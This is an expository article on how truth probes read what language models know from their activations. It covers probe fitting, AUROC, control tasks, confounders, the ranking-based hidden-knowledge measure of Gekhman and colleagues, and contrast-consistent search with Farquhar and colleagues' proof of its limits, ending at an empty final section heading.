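# Probe readouts as a measure of what a language model knows

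## What a probe is and what it is asked to measure

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and predicts some property of the text the network is processing. Researchers began training probes in the mid-2010s, mostly to find out which grammatical properties networks represent. More recently, they have trained probes to predict whether statements are true. Such a probe takes a large language model's activity as the model processes a statement like "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and returns a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). When a probe separates true statements from false ones better than the model's own answers do, some researchers conclude that the model has knowledge it does not express, or even that it is dishonest. Whether either conclusion is justified depends on what the probe measures.

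### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains the process with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the phrase into five tokens and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then rewrites these vectors. At each layer, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at "plays" can reflect "Mike" and "Trout" but not "for". The model uses the last layer's vector at "the" to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, might get the highest probability.

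An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token statement therefore yields 320 activations, and a researcher has to choose among them. Researchers usually choose the last token, often the full stop, because the model has processed the whole statement only at that position. They agree less on which layer to use, and Poulis and colleagues train a separate probe at every layer.

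### Fitting a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled true and false statements through the model and stores one activation, *h*, for each. A linear probe has a weight for every number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each number times its weight, and the sigmoid function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. In logistic regression, the standard method, training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The vector *w* is the probe's truth direction. Training the probe does not change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on statements held out of the training.

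Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. In the invented data below, truth adds (2, 0) to an activation and the word "Tokyo" adds (1, 1).

| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b, difference of means | w·h + b, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 0) | −3 | −1 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in France | true | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
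| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The difference-of-means probe needs no training. The true statements average (2.5, 0.5) and the false ones (0.5, 0.5), so *w* is the difference, (2, 0), and *b* = −3 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. "Paris is in France" then gets p = σ(1) = 0.73 and "Tokyo is in Japan" gets σ(3) = 0.95. Logistic regression finds a different direction, proportional to (1, −1), because that direction leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The resulting probe, with *b* = −1, cancels the effect of "Tokyo" completely.

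Both probes classify all four statements correctly, but they find different directions for truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a case of this kind to argue for the difference of means, on the grounds that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference when another feature overlaps with truth. The tilt helps on new data of the same kind. A false statement with a stronger Tokyo feature, at (3, 3), gets a wrong score of 3 from the difference of means and a correct −1 from logistic regression. But a true statement at (2, 2), where some unrelated feature has raised the second number, gets a correct 1 from the difference of means and a wrong −1 from logistic regression. With 4,096 dimensions, many more directions fit the training statements equally well.

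### An early truth probe, and how to score one

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give an early example of a supervised probe. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took true statements from a table of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by using a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their classifier was not linear but a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

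Average accuracy at the best of the five layers they tried was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, both open models from Meta. Guessing gives 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that the wording of the statements did not reveal the answers. For OPT-6.7b, accuracy ranged from 64% to 71% depending on the layer. Picking the best layer by its test score somewhat inflates a probe's measured accuracy. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses Azaria and Mitchell's method, picks the layer on a separate development set instead.

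Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the researcher counts a sentence as true. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, accuracy at the 28th layer was 64% with a threshold of 0.5. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

AUROC does not depend on where the line between true and false is drawn. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy with the line at 0.5 is four out of six. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Dividing all six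 scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.89 because the order does not change. For the same reason, AUROC does not measure calibration, for example whether 80% of the statements that score 0.8 are true.

### Why researchers do not simply ask the model

Asking a model what it knows is easier than probing it, but there are reasons to distrust the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that common training objectives do not reward truth as such. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings may output errors that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the output is poor evidence of what the model has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a model asked about its beliefs need not retrieve the relevant internal information. It only has to produce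 an answer that fits its training.

Some false outputs have a more mundane cause. A model generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that opens with "Pluto is the smallest", a plausible start that is very hard to finish correctly. The model can also produce an error because the correct answer's probability is split among many phrasings, or because random sampling happens to pick a bad token. A probe might well mark the finished sentence as false in any of these cases. The probe and the output would then disagree, but the disagreement would not be evidence of deceit.

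The output also holds more than its text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, have a model propose an answer, show the answer back to it, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of the word "True". They call this number P(True). A closely related score is the logit margin, the logit of one answer word minus the logit of the other. If only "True" and "False" are possible, then

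P(True) = σ(logit of "True" − logit of "False"),

which has the same form as a probe. The resemblance goes further, since the margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's activation (after a rescaling step). The difference is in where the weights come from. Training on text fixed the weights behind the logit margin, while a researcher's truth labels fix the weights of a supervised probe.

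Probing for truth assumes that the model encodes truth somewhere in its activations, in a form that a simple classifier can read. Azaria and Mitchell offer a reasonable argument that it should. They suggest that text following "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct a misconception, while text following "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to other planets, so a model that tracks truth predicts the next words better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model that developed such an encoding. Their training data grouped true statements with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions. This shows one way a truth encoding could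 arise, but it leaves some doubt about what the direction represents, because in such data "this statement is true" and "this is the reliable kind of text" lead to the same predictions.

### Decodable information and used information

A high probe score shows that one can decode a property from the activations, but not that the model encodes the property in any interesting sense or uses it. Researchers studying grammar probes had worked through both problems before truth probes became common.

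The trouble starts with the probe's own capacity to learn. As Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe, if an activation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. An activation that recorded nothing but the words "Paris is in France" would be enough for a probe that had learned geography from its labels. To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments, and they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, with activations from the language model ELMo, the results were:

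| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. This is a good part of why researchers prefer linear probes. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check on their non-linear classifier. It reached 86.4% on its training data with the real labels and 62.5% with randomly shuffled labels.

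High selectivity is not enough to show that a probe has learned truth. Random labels break the link to a confounder as thoroughly as they break the link to truth, so a probe that has learned the confounder will also look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still teaches selectivity as the baseline check and describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Truth is also a property of whole sentences, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

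Controls can also target a specific confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only usable cue. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This control does not rule out confounders other than position.

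Even if a probe passes every such control, it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov attributes this to researchers training the model and the probe in separate steps, with nothing in the second step depending on what the model does with the information. He describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Their probes could still learn to predict that property. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from activations and found that erasing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce the model's performance by much. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations and improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. Models therefore use some of the information that probes find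 but not all of it, and researchers have to intervene on the activations to tell which.

### Three questions inside "valid"

When researchers ask whether a truth probe is valid, they may have quite different things in mind.

A probe's score may follow a confounder instead of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a clear example. If every training example comes from a context where the prescribed answer is also the true one, fitting the probe to those examples cannot separate truth from what was prescribed. The probe can then fail in other contexts, even though truth remains linearly decodable from the same activations.

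A probe might also track the labeller's view of what is true when the researcher wants to measure the model's. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by having four models answer questions on mathematics and films, then asking each model in a separate prompt whether its answer was correct. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so Lu looked at the conflicts, which were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed (14 × 14 = 197, for example). In all eight tests across subjects, a difference-of-means direction fitted only to correctness labels ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones. Lu used only confident judgements, on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the result does not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

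A probe that follows a model's self-judgement is a poor measure of truth but perhaps a decent measure of the model's view. But Lu obtained the self-judgements by asking the model, so a probe that merely reproduces them gives no evidence of knowledge missing from the output. A character's view can also affect the readout. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), several earlier probes scored below chance on one variant of a test built around personas with beliefs that contradict the facts.

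Subtracting an output score from a probe score gives a meaningful gap only if the two share a common scale, which raw probabilities do not provide. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the logistic probe's *w* and *b* by ten changes no classification, but it moves p for "Paris is in France" from 0.73 to 0.99995. If the model's P(True) were 0.70, the gap would grow from 0.03 to 0.30 with no change in the model.

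Accuracy and AUROC avoid that problem, but they still favour whichever method gets more labelled data or tuning. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 71% on OPT-6.7b, against 54% for prompts that asked the model directly, but it had learned from more than 4,600 labelled statements, while the prompts contained three or five. Adjusting the outputs can also change the comparison. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the unsupervised method CCS, found that the models they tested were biased towards one answer word. When they shifted the cut-off on the logit margin so that the two answers came out equally often, average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.2%. Without that shift, a probe's lead over the outputs would have been 4.4 points larger.

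## How hidden knowledge is computed from probe scores

Raw probe scores and raw output probabilities are on different scales, but both can rank answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use these rankings to give an unusually explicit definition of hidden knowledge. They collect many candidate answers to one question and score each answer twice, once with a probe and once with numbers from the model's output. They then check which score more often ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

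### A knowledge score built on rankings

A fact in this framework has a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("France", capital, "Paris"). The candidate answers are the names of all things of the same type as the object, in this case cities, in every wording. Some candidates are correct ("Paris", "The city of Paris") and the rest are incorrect. A scoring function S takes a question q and an answer a, and returns a number. For one question,

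K_q = (pairs in which S(q, correct answer) > S(q, incorrect answer)) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

K is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. K* is 1 if K equals 1, which means every pair is in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A random order gives a K of 0.5 on average. A tie counts as a failure because the formula requires the correct answer to score strictly higher.

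K always depends on the choice of S. Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring function internal if it can use the model's activations and external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of one internal function > highest average K of any external function + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. In their experiment, they set it by requiring statistical significance at the 5% level.

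A single good probe is enough for the left side of this inequality, but the right side covers every possible output score, and an experiment can try only a few. Trying another output score can narrow the measured gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores. The first two measure how readily the model would produce an answer. One is the answer's likelihood, which is the product of its token probabilities, and the other adjusts that likelihood for length so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The third, P(True), measures how readily the model would accept an answer, and they computed it as the probability of the reply "A" (correct) relative to "B" (incorrect). For the internal score, they used the output of a linear probe on an activation that the model computes from the question and answer together.

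### The Volvo B58

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma 2 9B, six candidate answers received these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-adjusted likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
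| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", and K falls to 2/8. P(True) does much better on "Volvo Buses" but gives it exactly the same score as "BMW Group". The tie counts as a failure, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1. A random order would do this one time in 15.

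Gekhman and colleagues describe K* = 1 as perfect knowledge. Yet the probe's highest score here is only 0.465, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would classify all six answers as wrong, including the two correct ones. The other correct answer, "Volvo", beats "BMW Group" by only 0.015, but K counts this pair the same as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Because K measures ranking rather than confidence, "the model knows the answer perfectly" means here only that the probe scores both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

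The result also depends on which candidates are in the set. If the only candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have a K of 1. Scoring answers by whether they share a word with the question would also match the probe here, because both correct answers do and none of the wrong ones does. Testing whether the probe relies on such a cue takes many questions, preferably ones whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but this one passed the filter because its reference answer is "Volvo Buses".

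### Why rank answers to the same question

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, like many others, judged one statement at a time. Gekhman and colleagues object that a probe can do this well by detecting uncertainty. A model with no information about who makes the B58 may still encode that "Stellantis" is a doubtful answer, and a probe that detects this doubt will correctly reject it. To get a high K, however, a probe must score the right answer above most of the plausible wrong ones, which is hard to do consistently if the model has no information about the fact.

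Pooling answers to different questions causes a related problem, because some questions are easier than others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. Only one of the answers to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and K would be 0.

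Real confidence scores show the same difference. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 answers per question from nine models and computed a measure very close to K for four ways of getting a model's confidence in an answer. Having the model state its confidence as 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005 after rescaling, but was the worst at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, putting only 52.2% of pairs in the right order. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ordered 62.3% of pairs correctly.

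Differences in difficulty between questions can also make a probe seem to detect information that only its own model has. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well in most cases. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. A model's own activations had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. Difficulty cannot help a probe rank candidate answers to the same question, because it is the same for all of them.

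A model's general tendency to reply "correct" could produce a large gap in accuracy, but not in K. Burns and colleagues had to shift a cut-off because their models favoured one answer word. K needs no such shift because it depends only on the order of the answers, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logit margins behind P(True).

### Questions, samples and labels

Gekhman and colleagues studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the knowledge base Wikidata, and cover four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The researchers chose these relations because their answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Each model had about 1,700 test questions.

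For each question, the researchers recorded the model's greedy answer, which always takes the most probable next token, and sampled 1,000 more answers according to the model's probabilities. Sampling produces difficult wrong answers such as "BMW", whereas random company names would mostly be too easy. But for 64% of questions on average, the samples did not include the reference answer, so they added it by hand. They dropped about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct and there was nothing to rank.

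Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the reference. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimate that it is over 99% accurate. Incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 60 to 1, so high accuracy is easy to reach, and precision, the share of answers marked correct that are correct, is more informative. Precision ranged from 91% for manufacturers to 100% for record labels. Exact string matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, so a judge of this kind was probably necessary. The judge's errors matter most for K*, because a single wrong label can flip it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This is partly why Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure.

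### Training the probe on facts the model knows

The probe also needed labelled answers, and Gekhman and colleagues saw a risk in both usual ways of getting them. Some researchers pair correct answers with invented wrong ones. The model often assigns invented answers a low likelihood, so the probe may learn likelihood instead of correctness. Others label answers that the model generated. The correct ones then come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer. Such a probe could do well across questions but rank the answers to a single question poorly.

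Gekhman and colleagues' alternative, knowledge-aware probing, takes both its correct and wrong examples from questions the model can answer. They kept training questions for which the greedy answer exactly matched the reference, and used that answer as the correct example. For the wrong example, they sampled 200 more answers at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, and picked an incorrect one at random. The idea is that if the model knows the fact, its activations should show that the first answer is right and the second is wrong. The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, and did not overlap with the test questions. They trained one probe per layer and chose the best layer on about 200 separate questions.

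The paper does not test whether the usual methods cause the problems it describes. Its argument doesn't depend on this, because one successful internal function is enough to show hidden knowledge. But its own method also has risks. A correct greedy answer may be a lucky guess. Likelihood also still correlates with correctness in the training data, since the correct examples are greedy answers and the wrong ones are high-temperature samples. The results suggest that the probe learned more than likelihood, because it sometimes gives the top rank to answers that the model almost never produces.

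The form of the names is a confounder that is harder to dismiss. Every correct training example matches the dataset's version of the name, as does every reference answer that the researchers add by hand at test time. If the probe learned to favour names in that form, its K would rise without any knowledge of the facts. Wrong candidates such as "BMW" can also be in standard form, which limits the effect, but the study does not measure how large the effect is.

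### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher average K than every output score for all three models on all four relations, and all twelve differences were statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 is a 40% gap, and so is a rise from 0.60 to 0.84. Because K can't exceed 1, the gap can't be larger than 25% if an output score reaches 0.80.

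P(True) was the best output score in every case, and it is the reason for Llama's small gap. The probe's lead over the two likelihood scores was considerably larger. Showing Llama the answer and asking whether it is correct therefore recovers some of the knowledge it seems unable to express. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) go further in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, arguing that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output logits. The three models are also small, mainly because the method takes a lot of compute, and *LUMOS* finds that the gap between encoded and expressed knowledge narrows as models get larger.

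### Known answers that never appear

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe nevertheless put the reference answer first in some of these cases once the researchers had added it. Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for answers that a model knows but never generates:

- The 9% figure counts questions where the probe ranks the reference answer above every incorrect candidate, although that answer did not appear once in 1,000 samples.
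- The 7.2% figure requires that no correct answer appeared in the samples, that the reference answer has a likelihood below 0.01, and that K* is 1.

The paper does not reconcile the two descriptions. The likelihood condition can explain very little of the difference, because an answer with a likelihood of 0.01 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. A more probable explanation is that the 9% includes questions where the model gave a correct answer in other words. For example, the samples for the Volvo question included "Volvo" but not "Volvo Buses", so the question meets the first description but fails the first condition of the second.

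Neither figure requires P(True) to fail. The model may never produce some of these answers but may still accept them if it sees them. Such answers are evidence of a limit on generation. They count as hidden knowledge under the formal definition only if every output score ranks them worse than the probe does.

Experiments without probes also suggest that models fail to produce answers they partly know. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random first token lowered accuracy. This is consistent with how likelihood is computed. An answer's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a very low probability for the first token can keep the answer out of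 the samples even if the model would readily complete it once started. The first token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones of the same answer type and prior probability, and found that models continued the correct ones more confidently.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve a model's answers. They scored all the samples for each question and took the top one as the final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

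| Final answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing by likelihood instead gave almost half of that gain. The comparison leaves out P(True), the output score with the highest K, so it doesn't show whether the probe is the best way to choose. When at least one sampled answer was correct, the probe's top choice was correct a little over half the time (23.7% out of 44.3%). Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were guesses, which a probe for knowledge wouldn't be expected to rank above wrong answers.

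Adding the reference answer by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%. This can't be used as a method because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy the models lose by never generating some answers. The gains over greedy answers also don't follow the size of the gap in K. Gemma had the largest gap but improved by only one percentage point, while Llama had the smallest gap and improved by 3.3 points. K counts every pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, but only the top answer affects accuracy.

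### What the comparison assumes

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labels but computed the output scores without them. They kept the tested facts out of the training set, so the probe can't have learned those facts from the labels. But the training and test questions cover the same four relations, so the probe could have learned what a correct answer to this kind of question tends to look like. One could use the same labels to choose the best wording for P(True), or to combine the three output scores into one. The combined score would still count as external under the definition, and it might have a higher K than any of the three alone. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't run the control that Ashuach and colleagues used, which was to train a probe on a different model's activations, so it is unclear how much of the probe's ranking depends on information specific to the model.

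The definition averages K over all wordings of a question, but the study used one wording per question to limit the cost. This makes it hard to tell whether a model cannot output a fact at all or only fails to do so with that wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Gekhman co-wrote, asked four questions about each of 2,150 facts, with two wordings in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the text that preceded them in Wikipedia. Without reasoning first, however, they could not reliably answer the questions for 25–33% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. If so, part of the 40% gap could disappear under other wordings, but measuring how much would require repeating the study with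 them.

K also measures knowledge of each fact separately. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, but they did not test such related facts. A model could have a K of 1 for the maker of the Volvo B58 and still wrongly rank "engine" above "bus" when asked what the Volvo B58 is.

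## What unsupervised searches for truth find

Gekhman and colleagues could take their labels from Wikidata, but a question that no human can answer has no labels. Where labels exist, a probe may learn what the labellers believe instead of what is true, because the two agree on nearly every training example. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, add that measuring what a model knows would strictly require labels for the model's knowledge, and there is no well-defined procedure for producing them.

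Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argued that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way, so a search for this consistency should lead to truth.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two endings are "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs both halves through the model and stores an activation for each.

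The halves of each pair differ most obviously in their last word, "Yes" or "No". A probe that detected only "Yes" would score every pair consistently without distinguishing true answers from false ones. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It usually also rescales the spread of each group.

CCS then fits a linear probe to the normalised activations. Let p⁺ be the probe's score for the "Yes" half and p⁻ its score for the "No" half. Training minimises the average over all questions of

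loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores sum to one. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one score is zero. Each term alone has a useless solution, as the middle two rows show:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
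| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ because both estimate the chance that the answer is "Yes". In the first row, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes". The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻.

The loss cannot determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that scores every true statement 0 and every false one 1 also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy on the test set both ways and reported the higher figure. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means accuracy can never fall below 50%, and even a probe with random weights will average somewhat more than that. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions. If statements A and B score at opposite ends, then "A and B" must be false, so whichever end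 it scores at is the false one.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference, story endings and common sense. They compared it with the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer word. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with logistic regression on labelled contrast pairs as a ceiling.

| Model | Model output | CCS | Logistic regression |
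|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS led by an average of four points on the other five models. More than half of that lead came from T5, and without T5 the lead averaged slightly under two points. CCS also varied about half as much between prompt wordings as the outputs did.

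Two further results suggested that CCS had found something general. A single probe trained on all ten datasets reached 71.5%, about the same as separate probes for each. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. Most models' accuracy barely changed, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A measure of knowledge should stay accurate when a model's answers get worse, as CCS did here, but this does not show which property of the statements the probe was using.

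### Any yes/no feature fits the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from any other yes/no feature of the questions. Let *h* be such a feature, with the value 1 or 0 for each question, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the loss gives:

- consistency term: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
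- averaged prediction: (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h

The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's prediction for each question is simply *h*.

Suppose a researcher has four questions and someone has added "Banana" to the end of the first two prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. One probe follows the correct answer and another follows the added word:

| Question | Answer is "Yes" | Added word is "Banana" | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Word probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
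|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is the sun a planet? | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Total loss** | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct answers** | 4 of 4 | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both probes have a loss of zero, and so do probes for the other 14 ways to divide four questions into two groups. A supervised probe can also learn a confounder, but only one that agrees with the labels on the training questions. The word probe gets half of these questions wrong, so labels would have ruled it out.

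A second theorem covers probes whose loss is not zero. For any probe, one can construct another that has exactly the same loss but sorts the questions in any chosen way. The construction subtracts both scores from one for each question whose answer must change. For instance, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15.

This proof requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, so a probe that can output only one constant does best at 0.4, when 0.4 and 0.6 should do equally well. Farquhar and colleagues credit Fabien Roger with noticing this bias. Their version uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the loss in the example 0.02 both before and after the change.

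The theorems do not determine which feature training will find. They show that suitable probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may not be able to compute them from a model's activations, and training may not find them even if it can. CCS could still find truth in practice. If it does, the activations, the prompts and the training procedure are the reason, since the loss is equally low for the alternative features.

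### Banana and Shed

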